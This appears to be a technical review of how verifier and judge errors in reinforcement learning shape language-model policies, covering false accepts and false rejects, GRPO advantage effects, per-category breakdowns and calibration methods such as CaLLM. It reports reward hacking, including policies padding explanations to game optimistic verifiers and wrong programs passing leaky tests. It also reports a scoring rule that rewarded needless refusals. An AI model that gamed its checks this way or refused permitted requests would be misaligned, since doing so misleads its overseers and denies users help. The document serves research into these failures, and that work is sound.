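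|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-based checker | 58.6% | 72.4% | 44.6% | 31.7% | 51.8% |
| Rule-based checker and TinyV | 68.7% | 73.4% | 43.4% | 32.4% | 54.5% |
| Easy-to-check problems, rule-based checker | 53.0% | 72.6% | 38.6% | 32.5% | 49.2% |

Rechecking raised the average from 51.82% to 54.46%, but nearly all of the gain came from HardVerify-Math, a set of 250 problems that the team chose because their answers are hard to check. The average gain on the other three tests was only 0.2 points. With Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the overall gain was similar (2.8 points), and the average gain on the other three tests was 1.6 points. So the false rejects mainly held the policy back on the kinds of problems where they were common.

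The exact size of the gain is uncertain. All 5,000 training problems had produced false rejects before, so rechecking would probably help less on an ordinary mix of problems. The rule-based checker graded the other three tests, so their scores could miss improvements on answers it can't read. Language models graded HardVerify-Math, and TinyV learned from language models' labels, so some of the 10-point gain on that test could come from leniency shared by TinyV and the graders.

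Gupta and Joshi point out that the team didn't report how often TinyV wrongly accepts answers. This matters because reducing false rejects isn't enough to make a good reward. In the coding experiment by Plesner and colleagues, the 4B judge had a low false-reject rate, yet the policy trained with it did much worse than the one trained with a 30B judge.

Many training datasets avoid false rejects by leaving out problems with hard-to-check answers, but this may also hurt the policy. In the last row of the table, the policy trained only on easy-to-check problems did worse on HardVerify-Math than the one whose checker often rejected its correct answers. Occasional credit for a category of problem therefore seems to be better than no practice on it, although the two sets of training problems also differed in other ways.

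### Why hard problems lose the most

Rule-based checkers reject correct answers because of how they are written. A judge without an answer key can also reject them because it can't solve the problem. In *Variation in Verification*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) had 15 language models judge one another's solutions to math, knowledge and reasoning problems, and ranked the problems by how often the models solved them. As the problems got harder, the judges recognized fewer of the correct solutions, but their ability to spot incorrect ones showed no clear trend. The false-reject rates that Gupta and Joshi cite, 49.0% for the hardest quarter of problems and 0.6% for the easiest, come from this experiment.

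The judges often worked out their own answer and compared the solution with it. If the judge's answer was wrong, a correct solution looked wrong too. Another language model found this error in 39.1% of the false rejects on hard problems, so it explains much of the pattern, but not all.

In training, this would favor problems that the policy can already solve. Suppose 10% of its attempts at a hard prompt are correct. With a perfect judge, 57% of groups of eight attempts would contain at least one accepted attempt. If the judge rejects 49% of correct attempts, only 34% would. On an easy prompt where 90% of attempts are correct, a false-reject rate of 0.6% has almost no effect. The policy therefore keeps getting feedback on easy problems but loses much of it on those where it has the most room to improve. Gupta and Joshi also cite work showing that GRPO already underestimates advantages on hard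 prompts and overestimates them on easy ones, so the judge's errors would add to an existing bias.

The judges' false accepts make this worse. On math problems that the models solved only 10% to 30% of the time, even the better judges averaged about 65% accuracy across correct and incorrect solutions, which corresponds to a J of roughly 0.3. On equally hard reasoning problems, the judges did worse than chance, so J was negative. Rad and colleagues' analysis predicts that training on such verdicts would make the policy worse at those problems. A more capable judge helped little with the hard problems. The experiment measured only the judges, so the effects on training remain a prediction.

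### When refusing pays better than answering

A strict reward can also teach a policy to refuse tasks that it should do. Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning*, show this with a fixed scoring rule, not an AI judge. They trained Qwen3-VL models to answer questions about images and to refuse risky requests, with these rewards:

| Type of request | Reward for refusing | Reward for answering |
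|---|---|---|
| Risky | +3.0 | −3.0 |
| Ambiguous | +2.0 | +0.5 |
| Benign | −1.5 | +1.5 |

The reference response to an ambiguous request was an answer with a brief safety note, so the rule gave a needless refusal four times the reward of a good answer.

The rule also encourages caution on benign requests, even though it penalizes refusing them. If a policy can't tell whether a request is benign or risky, refusing pays better whenever the chance that it is risky exceeds one in three. In the training set without ambiguous requests, 36% of the requests were risky. Refusing everything would therefore earn an average of +0.12, while answering everything would earn −0.12. (This leaves out a length penalty, which also favors short refusals.)

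A larger vision-language model then judged whether each response was gaming the reward, for instance by refusing needlessly or ignoring the question. It flagged 42.6% of the 2B policy's responses when ambiguous requests were left out and 48.1% when they were included. Yao and colleagues report that refusals also became more common in the second case, and they blame the rule for excessive refusals.

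They also tried a reward that gave −0.2 for refusing an ambiguous request and added credit for matching a reference answer. The rates fell to 25.5% and 30.6%. These rates cover more than refusals, and the new reward changed several things, so we can't tell from them how many needless refusals the original rule caused. The credit for matching answers probably explains much of the improvement on the clear-cut requests, because refusing an uncertain request still had the higher expected reward whenever the chance of risk exceeded about 36%, almost the same threshold as before.

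The original rule scored good answers to ambiguous requests too low, but it also scored refusals too high, and GRPO's updates depend on the difference between their scores. A judge that gave both low scores would be more pessimistic overall, but it wouldn't push the policy toward refusing.

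## Do opposite leans produce different failures in the same experiment?

Arunkumar and colleagues trained the same policy against seven kinds of flawed verifier, some optimistic and some pessimistic. With two of the optimistic verifiers, the policy learned to pad its answers, and with another it soon stopped learning. The pessimistic ones either weakened learning or did no harm. But the verifiers that led to padding also made errors the policy could easily exploit, while the pessimistic ones' errors were mostly random or small. So the direction of the lean may not explain the different results.

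### Explaining why a request was blocked

The policy, Qwen3-4B, explains the decisions of a gate, which is a list of rules that allows or blocks an AI agent's requests. It reads a request, the rules and the gate's decision, then writes an explanation of two to four sentences. Each request has ten features, such as the user's role, the login level and whether the message contains credentials. A good explanation names the features that decided the outcome and leaves out the rest.

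The true reward is an F1 score, which combines two fractions. Precision ($P$) is the share of the cited features that really mattered. Recall ($R$) is the share of a complete reason that the explanation cites, where a complete reason is a set of features that guarantees the decision and contains nothing superfluous. The score is

$$F_1=\frac{2PR}{P+R},$$

minus penalties for excessive length or for stating the wrong decision.

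For example, suppose a gate blocks a request only if the user isn't logged in and the message contains credentials. An intern who isn't logged in tries to email credentials to a public website, and the gate blocks the request. Only two features matter:

| Features cited | True reward | Recall-only verifier | Sufficiency verifier | Outcome-only verifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Login level and credentials | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
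| Credentials | 0.67 | 0.50 | Below 1.00 | 1.00 |
| All ten | 0.33 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The last three columns show flawed verifiers from the experiment. The recall-only verifier ignores precision. The sufficiency verifier checks whether the cited features are enough to determine the decision, so an explanation that cites every feature always passes. The outcome-only verifier checks only that the explanation states the right decision.

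The other four kinds work as follows:

- The noisy verifier randomly changes which features it counts as cited. It flips each one with a probability of 5%, 15% or 30%.
- The coarse verifier can't tell related features apart, so an explanation can get credit for naming the wrong one.
- The outdated verifier is missing one of the gate's rules.
- The language-model judge, Claude Haiku, reads the explanation and lists the features it cites. The usual formula then calculates the score. This is a much narrower job than deciding whether an explanation is good.

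### Auditing the verifiers without a policy

Arunkumar and colleagues measured each verifier's signed gap and selection error on explanations they had written for 60 requests. Some explanations cited exactly the right features, while others cited half of the right features, all ten features, or only irrelevant ones. Others gave no reasons or stated the wrong decision. This audit needs no policy, so developers could run it before training.

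They then trained the policy for 150 steps with each verifier, using groups of eight attempts, and measured its true reward on 96 requests to gates it hadn't seen. The policy had already learned from example explanations and started at 0.731. Where the table gives two values, they come from two runs:

| Verifier | Signed gap in audit | Selection error | Steps with no update | True reward after training |
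|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | 0 | 0 | 11, 24 | 0.838, 0.905 |
| Sufficiency | +0.185 | 0.209 | 68, 51 | 0.667, 0.639 |
| Recall-only | +0.052 | 0.193 | 75 | 0.692 |
| Outcome-only | +0.163 | 0.453 | 137 | 0.714 |
| Coarse | +0.020 | 0.036 | 9, 12 | 0.844, 0.806 |
| Noisy, 5% | −0.027 | 0.080 | 0 | 0.821 |
| Noisy, 15% | −0.060 | 0.192 | 0, 0 | 0.678, 0.648 |
| Noisy, 30% | −0.117 | 0.351 | 0 | 0.641 |
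| Outdated | −0.083 | 0.066 | 16, 4 | 0.875, 0.840 |
| Language-model judge | −0.067 | 0.090 | 26 | 0.865 |

The researchers ran this version of the audit after these training runs had finished, so its fit to them is retrospective, but they ran it before the later replications.

### Four outcomes

The sufficiency verifier taught the policy to pad its explanations with extra features. In the first run, true reward on held-out requests fell from 0.731 to 0.667, while the verifier's score on the same requests was 0.940. The average number of features cited rose from 6.0 to 7.5 in that run and from 5.1 to 8.6 in the other, whereas both exact-reward policies ended at just under 4. One late explanation cited eight features when only three mattered, and the verifier gave it the maximum score although its true reward was 0.55. The recall-only verifier also taught padding. The padded explanations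 didn't get longer in words, so a length check would have missed the problem.

The outcome-only verifier saturated, leaving the policy nothing to learn from in 137 of 150 steps. The prompt already contains the decision, so nearly every attempt repeats it correctly and gets the same score. True reward ended at 0.714, within the margin of error of where it started. This policy fell far behind the exact-reward policies mainly because it didn't improve as they did.

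**Dilution.** With the noisy verifier, true reward was 0.821, 0.678 and 0.641 as the noise increased. "Dilution" is the paper's name for this, but it understates what happened, since the policies trained with 15% and 30% noise ended up worse than they started. Rad and colleagues' theory predicts that random errors slow learning without reversing it, as long as J stays positive. One possible reason for the decline is unstable training. When Arunkumar and colleagues used an earlier setup with a higher learning rate, smaller groups and no limit on the size of the gradient, the policy trained with 15% noise collapsed to 0.083. (These noise levels apply to each feature. At 15%, the verifier misreads at least one of the ten features in about 80% of explanations, so this is far more noise than flipping 15% of verdicts.)

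Policies trained on the outdated verifier did about as well as those trained on the exact reward, even though its scores ended up 0.31 to 0.38 below the true ones. It ranked most explanations correctly, and GRPO-style training discards a constant error. The coarse verifier also did little harm, although one of its two runs lost slightly more than the researchers had predicted.

The language-model judge did no measurable harm either, in a single run. The policy trained on it ended at 0.865, compared with an average of 0.871 for the exact reward. The researchers had informally expected reward hacking, because the judge gave the untrained policy's explanations 0.884 when their true reward was 0.731. In the audit, though, its average score was slightly too low, so whether it was optimistic or pessimistic depended on which explanations it scored. Its low selection error predicted the training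 result better than the direction of its lean did.

### A formula for the damage

Arunkumar and colleagues define damage as the true reward lost compared with exact-reward training. They fitted this relation:

$$\text{damage}\approx\beta\times s\times u,$$

where $s$ is the selection error and $u$ is the share of training steps that produce an update. The fitted $\beta$ is 1.81 for optimistic verifiers and 0.77 for pessimistic ones, so the same amount of misranking appears to do 2.3 times as much damage if the verifier is optimistic. The 95% interval for this ratio runs from 1.7 to 7.3.

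For the first sufficiency run, the formula predicts damage of 1.81 × 0.209 × 0.547 = 0.207, close to the actual damage of 0.204. It does much worse for the outcome-only verifier, predicting 0.071 when the actual damage was 0.158. This miss points to a flaw in the formula. If no step produced an update, the formula would predict zero damage, but the policy would stay at 0.731, which is 0.140 below the exact-reward average.

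The asymmetry also depends heavily on $u$. At nearly equal selection error, optimistic and pessimistic verifiers did about the same damage in the original runs:

| Verifier | Lean | Selection error | Damage in original runs | Damage in replication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sufficiency | Optimistic | 0.209 | 0.204, 0.232 | 0.083, 0.093 |
| Recall-only | Optimistic | 0.193 | 0.179 | 0.122 |
| Noisy, 15% | Pessimistic | 0.192 | 0.193, 0.223 | 0.018, 0.012 |

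The noisy verifier produced an update at every step, and the optimistic sufficiency verifier at only 55% to 66% of steps. Since the damage was similar, the sufficiency verifier looks more harmful per update. But the hacking probably prevented some updates, because once the policy pads every explanation, all eight attempts get full marks and the updates stop.

Refitting the original data with selection error alone gives slopes of 0.60 for optimistic verifiers and 0.76 for pessimistic ones, which reverses the asymmetry. This comparison isn't quite fair either, because the outcome-only verifier's high selection error comes mostly from ties, which stop learning but don't push the policy the wrong way. Without that verifier, the slopes are 1.01 and 0.76, a much smaller difference than the published one.

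The replication column is better evidence of an asymmetry. There, the optimistic verifiers did several times as much damage as the noisy one at similar selection error, with or without adjusting for $u$.

### What replicated

Arunkumar and colleagues rewrote the training code in a different framework and repeated the experiment with several configurations of Qwen3-4B and Phi-3.5-mini. The sufficiency verifier did some damage in all 10 new comparisons, and in 7 of them the damage was more than twice its standard error. Each policy trained with that verifier cited more features than its exact-reward counterpart. The slope was again steeper for optimistic verifiers, by a factor of 3.2, but the interval runs from 1.0 to 10.5, so the size of the asymmetry is very uncertain.

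The amount of damage didn't replicate. Damage from the sufficiency verifier averaged 0.218 in the original runs but was only 0.017 to 0.096 in the new ones. The researchers tested whether the number of trained parameters, the model's numerical precision or longer training could explain the difference, and none did.

They also conclude that a policy must be fairly competent before it can hack the verifier. When they gave Phi more practice on example explanations first, the damage rose from 0.017 to 0.087. But the standard errors are 0.039 and 0.031, so the difference could easily be chance.

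Training with the outcome-only verifier lowered performance by 0.019 in one replication run and 0.094 in another, even though the verifier's scores were almost perfect throughout. A policy that gets few updates can still drift without the drift showing in the verifier's score.

### Padding on real access rules

The researchers next tested policies trained on the artificial gates on five real sets of access rules, which they had adapted from public sources. The padding habit carried over:

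| Policy | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original Qwen3-4B | 0.717 | 0.800 | 0.728 |
| After learning from examples | 0.701 | 0.880 | 0.746 |
| Exact reward, first run | 0.754 | 0.829 | 0.740 |
| Exact reward, second run | 0.750 | 0.804 | 0.745 |
| Sufficiency verifier | 0.702 | 0.965 | 0.779 |

The policy that had learned to pad got the highest F1 score, although the differences in F1 are within the margin of error. Arunkumar and colleagues say that this overall score hid the damage. It did hide the padding, which is clear from the recall figure, but they also use F1 as the true reward, and by that measure padding did no harm here.

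Padding lowers the score less on these rules because some of them have very few features. If a request has three features and two of them matter, citing all three still gives an F1 score of 0.80, while citing all ten in the earlier example gives 0.33. Tasks with few features can therefore make padding look harmless.

Training directly on the real rules revealed little about the verifiers because the task was too easy. Even the exact reward produced no update in 85 of 150 steps, and none of the flawed verifiers did measurable damage.

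### Is the lean the cause?

The sign of a verifier's average error can't cause the damage by itself. Suppose we subtract 0.3 from every score the sufficiency verifier gives. Its signed gap changes from +0.185 to −0.115, so it is now pessimistic. But a constant shift doesn't change the training updates, so the policy still learns to pad. The damage predicted by the fitted formula would still fall from 0.207 to 0.088, because the formula would use the slope for pessimistic verifiers.

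The failure depends on which outputs the verifier overrates relative to others and whether the policy can produce them. The policy found padding easily because it already cited more features than it needed before training. Arunkumar and colleagues give much the same explanation, writing that the policy exploits "optimism about a behaviour the policy can reach". Their experiment can't separate the effect of optimism from that of reachability, because none of their pessimistic verifiers combined a high selection error with a consistent pattern for the policy to learn. The noisy verifier misranked many explanations, but at random, while the outdated verifier and the language-model judge made consistent errors but misranked few. Their advice to prefer pessimistic verifiers therefore goes further than this comparison supports.

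Other experiments show that optimistic errors can have different effects depending on how easy they are to exploit. When Egashira and colleagues had a verifier accept any answer whose length fell within a certain range, most versions only delayed learning, because the policy rarely learned to hit the range. The most harmful version accepted lengths of around 300, close to the average for policies trained with a perfect verifier. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, the two biases that policies never exploited concerned tone in one dataset and formatting in the other. The researchers suspect the policies rarely produced the favored tone or formatting in those datasets.

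The best example outside an artificial setup is *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (Zhang, 2026), which trained Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B on 250 Python problems. Half of the runs used the problems' original tests, about three per problem, which let some wrong programs through. The others used about 105 extra tests per problem. The original tests inflated the training reward by 8.4 points, but the policies trained with them scored only 0.2 points lower on new problems. Zhang puts the upper limit on this difference at 0.75 points, with 95% confidence.

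The false accepts were consistent, since the same wrong program always passes the same tests. But their share didn't grow during training, even when Zhang trained for twice as long. In the largest group of false accepts, all 55 wrong programs were different, so there was no single trick for the policy to learn. This fits Li and colleagues' finding that training mainly amplifies errors shared by many prompts. Zhang used small models, and a more capable one might find a trick that works across problems. Only about half of the apparent false accepts were definitely wrong programs, so the original tests were less optimistic than they first seemed.

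Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, show mathematically why a purely optimistic verifier can lead to either result. They assume a verifier that accepts every correct output and some wrong ones. Under idealized training without sampling noise, the share of accepted outputs that are wrong grows if and only if

$$(\bar s_H-\bar s_G)\cdot(\bar s_G-\bar s_N)+q\,\lVert\bar s_H-\bar s_G\rVert^2>0.$$

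The letters $G$, $H$ and $N$ stand for correct, wrongly accepted and rejected outputs. Each $\bar s$ is the direction to move the model's parameters to make its group more likely, and $q$ is the current share of accepted outputs that are wrong.

The second term is never negative and grows with $q$, so hacking can reinforce itself. The first term can have either sign. It is positive if learning to give correct outputs instead of rejected ones also favors the wrongly accepted outputs over the correct ones. This may happen with padding, since a policy that learns to cite the features that matter may also learn to cite more features in general. If the first term is negative enough, training reduces the share of wrong outputs even though the verifier never rejects them.

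### An experiment that would separate them

Arunkumar and colleagues' setup would work well for testing direction and exploitability separately. It would take four verifiers with the same selection error:

| | Random errors | Errors tied to the number of features cited |
|---|---|---|
| **Optimistic** | Raises the scores of randomly chosen poor explanations | Raises the scores of poor explanations that cite at least eight features |
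| **Pessimistic** | Lowers the scores of randomly chosen good explanations | Lowers the scores of good explanations that cite four features or fewer |

The existing experiment covers only two of these combinations at a high selection error. The sufficiency and recall-only verifiers resemble the top-right combination, and the noisy verifier resembles the bottom-left one.

If the direction of the errors determines the damage, both optimistic verifiers should do more damage than both pessimistic ones. If the pattern of the errors determines it, both verifiers in the right-hand column should do more damage, and both should train systems to pad their explanations. The pessimistic verifier would do this by not rewarding short, accurate explanations. If serious damage requires both optimism and patterned errors, only the optimistic verifier in that column should cause it.

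A useful addition would be a pessimistic verifier that penalizes something the policy can drop without getting worse, such as giving the rule's number. Egashira and colleagues' results with the LaTeX marker suggest that the policy would stop doing it. If so, the harm from a pessimistic verifier would depend on whether the policy has to get worse to avoid the false rejects.

One or two runs per verifier wouldn't be enough. The two exact-reward runs ended 0.067 apart, and if that spread is typical, reliably detecting a difference of 0.05 would take about 14 runs per verifier. Testing all four verifiers would take about 70 hours on the laptop used for the original experiment, at roughly 75 minutes per run.

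## Do per-category breakdowns catch a lean that the overall score hides?

Per-category breakdowns often reveal a lean that the overall score hides, because a judge can be too generous on one kind of task and too harsh on another, and the two errors can cancel in the overall score. Errors can also cancel within a category, so a useful breakdown gives the false-accept and false-reject rates for each category, not just the average gap. If the judge will supply the reward in training, splitting results by type of output usually matters more than splitting them by type of prompt.

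### How errors cancel

The signed gap depends on the true success rate as well as on the judge's error rates, so the same judge can look optimistic, pessimistic or unbiased. A judge that wrongly accepts 20% of bad work and wrongly rejects 10% of good work would give these results:

| True success rate | Reported success rate | Signed gap | Wrong verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 34% | +14 points | 18% |
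| 67% | 67% | 0 | 13% |
| 90% | 83% | −7 points | 11% |

A developer who checked this judge on an agent that succeeds two-thirds of the time would find no lean, even though 13% of the verdicts were wrong. The agents in the top and bottom rows differ by 70 points in actual success rate, but by only 49 points according to the judge's verdicts.

Errors can also cancel between categories. Here is a made-up judge marking 320 runs of an office agent:

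| Task | Good runs | Bad runs | False-accept rate | False-reject rate | True success rate | Reported success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Websites | 50 | 50 | 40% | 4% | 50% | 68% |
| Spreadsheets | 50 | 50 | 4% | 40% | 50% | 32% |
| Email | 80 | 40 | 20% | 10% | 67% | 67% |
| All | 180 | 140 | 21% | 17% | 56% | 56% |

The problem doesn't show in the bottom row, where the reported success rate is exactly right and the two overall error rates are similar. But the judge overstates success on websites by 18 points and understates it on spreadsheets by 18. Someone deciding where to use the agent would conclude that it is twice as good at websites, when it is equally good at both.

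The email row shows why the average gap isn't enough. Its gap is zero, but 16 of the 120 verdicts are wrong, and the gap would change for an agent with a different success rate. A new agent that succeeded on only 20% of email tasks would appear to succeed on 34%. The two error rates are enough to calculate the gap at any success rate, but they can't be recovered from the gap alone.

Real judges show the same pattern. Gupta and Joshi report the errors of GPT-4o-mini, the weaker of the two training judges in the rubric experiments by Mahmoud and colleagues. In medicine, 10.3% of its verdicts were false accepts and 6.8% were false rejects, so about 17% were wrong and the gap was +3.5 points. In science, the figures were 19.8% and 4.4%, so about 24% were wrong and the gap was +15.4 points. The gap was more than four times as large in science, but the share of wrong verdicts was only about 1.4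 times as large, so comparing the gaps alone exaggerates how much better the judge was in medicine.

### What breakdowns have revealed

The clearest example comes from rule-based checkers. Xin (2026), in *Where the Verifier Fails*, tested four math checkers on answers known to be right or wrong. Some were correct answers with a change that didn't affect their meaning, such as an added period, so any rejection was a false reject. Others were off by one, so any acceptance was a false accept.

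One checker accepted 16% of the off-by-one answers overall. But when Xin grouped the answers by size, the checker had accepted none of the 1,081 cases where the right answer was below 10,000, and all of the 206 where it was 10,000 or more. It allowed a relative error of 0.01%, which is exactly the difference between 10,000 and 10,001. The checker would therefore accept every off-by-one answer from a policy trained on problems with large answers, and none from a policy trained on problems with small ones.

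The false rejects were concentrated too. A widely used library, in its default setting, rejected about 20% of the correct rewrites. Whitespace and punctuation, such as a stray line break or period, caused 93% of those rejections, though developers had blamed such failures on the difficulty of reading mathematical notation. The library accepted every unreduced fraction.

Xin's results also show why a breakdown should count missing verdicts. The checker with the off-by-one problem crashed on every answer written as a set. If a program treats a crash as a rejection, the checker appears to have a false-accept rate of zero on sets, even though it never judged one.

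Breakdowns have exposed similar problems in other experiments. Two Gemini models had the same overall accuracy on robot videos, but their pass/fail error rates showed that they leaned in opposite directions. For one math source, more than half of the rejections were mistakes, compared with 38.5% across the whole dataset. When Arunkumar and colleagues moved their policies to real access rules, recall showed padding that the F1 score did not show.

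A judge that is better overall can be no better in a particular category. In *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, replacing a 1.7B Qwen3 judge with a 32B one raised accuracy from 46% to 68% on a set of comparisons designed to be tricky. On two other datasets, accuracy fell from 78% to 77% and from 60% to 53%. Both drops are within the margin of error, but they give no sign that the larger judge was better on those datasets. These results show only that a judge's reliability varies by dataset, because accuracy doesn't reveal a lean.

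### Wrong rewards on predictable tasks

Zhang tested whether a breakdown made before training can predict where a faulty verifier will reward wrong work. This was the experiment where half of the training runs used leaky unit tests and half used a much larger set of tests. Before any training, Zhang sampled 16 programs per task from the untrained model and ran them through both sets. A task counted as leaky if some programs that passed the original tests failed the extra ones, as happened in 77 of the 250 training tasks.

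Zhang also fixed the main analysis in advance. The leaky tests would count as harmless if they lowered the policy's score on new problems by less than 1.5 points. On average they looked harmless by that standard, since the upper limit on the drop was 0.75 points.

During training, roughly 15% of the rewarded attempts were false accepts overall, but the share was 45.9% on the flagged tasks and 2.1% on the rest. Tasks that were leakier before training also tended to have a larger share of false accepts during training. The correlation was 0.80, and controlling for difficulty barely changed it. Two other small models gave similar results, with differences of 45.6 and 34.4 points between flagged and unflagged tasks. Repairing the 18 worst test sets would remove about half of the false accepts.

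In 12% of the groups with at least one accepted attempt, every accepted attempt was a false accept, so only programs that failed the extra tests received positive advantage.

The extra tests have errors too, though, and only about half of the false accepts were definitely wrong programs. Zhang's first review put the figure at 69%, but it fell to 48% (interval 36% to 61%) as Zhang recognized more cases where the extra tests were at fault, for instance because they rejected correct code or used invalid inputs. Some of the "leaky" tasks may therefore just have had bad extra tests. Mistakes in the labels can cluster by category, as the judge's mistakes do, and make a breakdown misleading.

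Did the policies end up worse at the kinds of tasks where the tests were leaky? At first sight, yes. On 47 new tasks that the same audit flagged, policies trained with the leaky tests scored 1.6 points lower than the others. On the 81 unflagged tasks, the difference was 0.03 points. But Zhang hadn't planned this comparison, and it doesn't hold up well:

- Five tasks account for 60% of the difference.
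- Zhang listed 106 reasonable ways to choose the categories and run the test. After correcting for that choice, the p-value was between 0.09 and 0.39, depending on the method.
- In the second model, the difference had the opposite sign, with the leaky tests giving slightly better results on the flagged tasks. In the third, it was positive but too uncertain to count as support.

So the breakdown reliably showed where the wrong rewards were, but it didn't predict what the policy would learn from them. This is probably in large part because the wrong programs had little in common, as discussed in the previous section.

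### Types of prompt and types of output

Most breakdowns sort the work by type of prompt, such as subject, language or difficulty. When the judge is used for GRPO training, these breakdowns can flag a harmless lean and miss a serious one.

Suppose a judge adds 0.2 to every score in geometry and subtracts 0.2 from every score in algebra. A breakdown by subject would show two large leans in opposite directions. But GRPO would cancel each lean separately, because all attempts at a given problem get the same bonus or penalty.

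Now suppose the judge adds a bonus $\delta$ to any answer that ends with a confident summary, whatever the subject. If a fraction $m$ of the attempts at a prompt have such an ending, the average score rises by $m\delta$. After GRPO subtracts the average, the bonus has this effect:

$$\text{with the ending: } +(1-m)\,\delta,\qquad \text{without it: } -m\,\delta.$$

With $\delta=0.2$ and $m=0.25$, answers with the confident ending gain 0.15 and the others lose 0.05, so training would favor the ending on every prompt. (Dividing by the standard deviation changes the size of these numbers, but not their signs.) A breakdown by subject would show almost nothing, because the judge's average lean is only 0.05 in every subject.

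As the policy adopts the habit, $m$ approaches 1, the average lean grows toward 0.2, and the push toward the habit shrinks to zero. The average lean is therefore easiest to see after the policy has learned the habit.

A breakdown by type of prompt is still useful for yes/no verdicts because two things don't cancel. The first is Youden's J, which sets the average strength of the training signal. In the office example, J is 0.56 for both websites and spreadsheets, so without the division by the standard deviation, the policy would learn about equally fast from both despite their opposite leans. A breakdown can also reveal a category where J is close to zero or negative. The second is how often a group contains no correct attempt, since a false accept does the most damage in those groups.

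Prompt categories also matter more when the training method compares attempts across prompts. Some methods imitate every attempt that the judge accepts. In the office example, such a method would copy 68 website runs, including 20 failures, and 32 spreadsheet runs, including 2 failures. The agent would get more practice on websites and learn more mistakes there.

Some errors depend on both the prompt and the output. Xin's off-by-one error occurs only on prompts with large answers, so a breakdown by prompt would find it. But on those prompts, the checker accepts near misses and rejects other wrong answers, and the policy learns from that contrast.

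Useful output categories would include length, language, format, whether an agent claims to have finished, and whether it stopped early. They are harder to choose than prompt categories because the policy develops its habits during training, after the list of prompts already exists.

### Calibrating many groups at once

Developers could correct the judge in every category rather than only measure it there. This is the idea behind *multicalibration*, which Hébert-Johnson and colleagues introduced in 2018. It requires a predictor's probabilities to be calibrated both overall and within each of many groups, which may overlap.

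*A CallM Judge Is a Better Judge* (2026) applies the idea to judges that compare two answers. The judge outputs its confidence that a person would prefer the first answer. A group might contain all the comparisons in which the first answer is longer, or all those in which only the second answer comes from the judge's own model family. The method, CaLLM, adjusts this confidence afterwards without changing the judge.

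CaLLM also splits the comparisons within each group into *confidence bands*, because errors can cancel within a group. Suppose that when the first answer is longer, the judge is 90% confident in it half the time and 30% confident the other half. People prefer the first answer in 70% of the high-confidence comparisons and 50% of the low-confidence ones. The judge's average confidence is 60%, and people prefer the first answer 60% of the time, so the group shows no average gap even though the judge's confidence is 20 points too high in one band and 20 points too low in the other.

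The paper therefore defines the bias on a group $g$ as the largest gap in any band $I$:

$$\text{bias}_g=\max_I\Bigl|\,\mathbb{E}\bigl[\,Y-f\;\big|\;\text{group } g,\ f\in I\,\bigr]\Bigr|,$$

where $f$ is the judge's confidence and $Y$ is 1 if a person prefers the first answer and 0 otherwise.

CaLLM needs a set of comparisons with human labels. It gives a correction algorithm the judge's confidence and a numerical summary of how the two texts differ. The algorithm searches for groups of comparisons and bands of confidence in which the judge's confidence is consistently too high or too low, and adjusts it. Developers can also specify which comparisons belong to a known group, such as "the first answer is longer".

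For a group that developers name, the guarantee is

$$\text{bias}_g\le\max_I\frac{\alpha\,\tau_g}{P(\text{group } g \text{ and band } I)}.$$

Here $\alpha$ is the error the algorithm tolerates, and $\tau_g$ measures the expected random variation, which grows with the square root of the group's size. If one group is a hundred times rarer than another but otherwise similar, its guarantee is about ten times weaker.

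The guarantee for unnamed groups includes an extra term, among others, that is the product of the part of the judge's error that the numerical summary misses and the part of the group's membership that it misses. This term is small if the summary captures either one well, so CaLLM can correct a bias that nobody has named or noticed. But the researchers prove that the term can't be removed in general. They construct a case in which a bias against one group remains even though the algorithm detects no miscalibration in the judge.

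On five datasets of human preferences, with Muse-Glimmer-30B as the judge, CaLLM reduced error by a median of 64% for biases related to position, 60% for length and 46% for model family. The five comparison methods, which included the judge's raw confidence, reached at most 36%, 22% and 31%. In all 14 combinations of dataset and bias, CaLLM also beat methods that apply one correction to every comparison, which is good evidence that correcting by group removes error that a single overall correction can't.

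Naming the groups reduced the error further on every dataset, by about a third on average for length. Accuracy also rose by about 4.6 points on average compared with the original judge. Some of that gain may come from the algorithm learning directly what people like, rather than from removing bias, since it had access to the content of many labelled answers (the largest dataset has almost 74,000 comparisons). Running the same algorithm without the judge's confidence would show how much of the accuracy comes from the judge.

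### From calibration to training

The researchers tested CaLLM on fixed sets of comparisons, not as a reward for training, and left the scoring of single answers to future work. No published study seems to have calibrated a judge category by category and then trained a policy with that judge.

The closest is probably Agnihotri and Kapoor (2026), in *Calibrated Decision Rewards*, who trained on a judge with a single overall calibration. Their judge reads a math problem and a response, without the answer key, and gives the probability that the final answer is correct. They fitted two numbers, $a$ and $b$, on 1,024 labelled responses from other models, so that

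$$\text{reward}=\sigma\bigl(a\cdot\text{logit}(p)+b\bigr),$$

where $p$ is the judge's original probability, the logit converts it to log-odds, and $\sigma$ converts the adjusted value back to a probability.

Training Qwen3-1.7B on this reward raised its accuracy on MATH-500 from 72.2% to 76.8%, almost the same as training with the answer key (76.9%). Random rewards raised it by only 0.65 points. During training, the judge's average calibration error was 0.074, about half the error of a judge using the same underlying model's ordinary token probabilities.

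Here too, the good overall figure hid an optimistic lean on hard problems. In a training run on only 1,758 problems that the policy usually failed, the judge gave the policy's answers an average 0.28 probability of being correct, but only 17% were. The policy trained on the judge's scores reached 74.1%, compared with 75.3% for the one trained on the answer key.

Agnihotri and Kapoor attribute this shortfall to the overconfidence, which is doubtful for two reasons. The difference isn't statistically significant, so there may be no shortfall to explain. Also, an overestimate that was equal for all attempts at a problem would cancel out, so the overconfidence could matter only if it was larger for some wrong answers than for others. The average of 0.28 doesn't show that it was.

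Their calibration is an increasing function of the judge's original probability, so it changes the distance between two scores but never their order. If the judge prefers a padded wrong answer to a plain correct one, it will still do so after calibration. Calibrating separately by subject or difficulty can't reorder attempts at the same prompt either, because they all belong to the same category. Correcting by type of output can change the order, so something like CaLLM could in principle help in training where an overall calibration can't.

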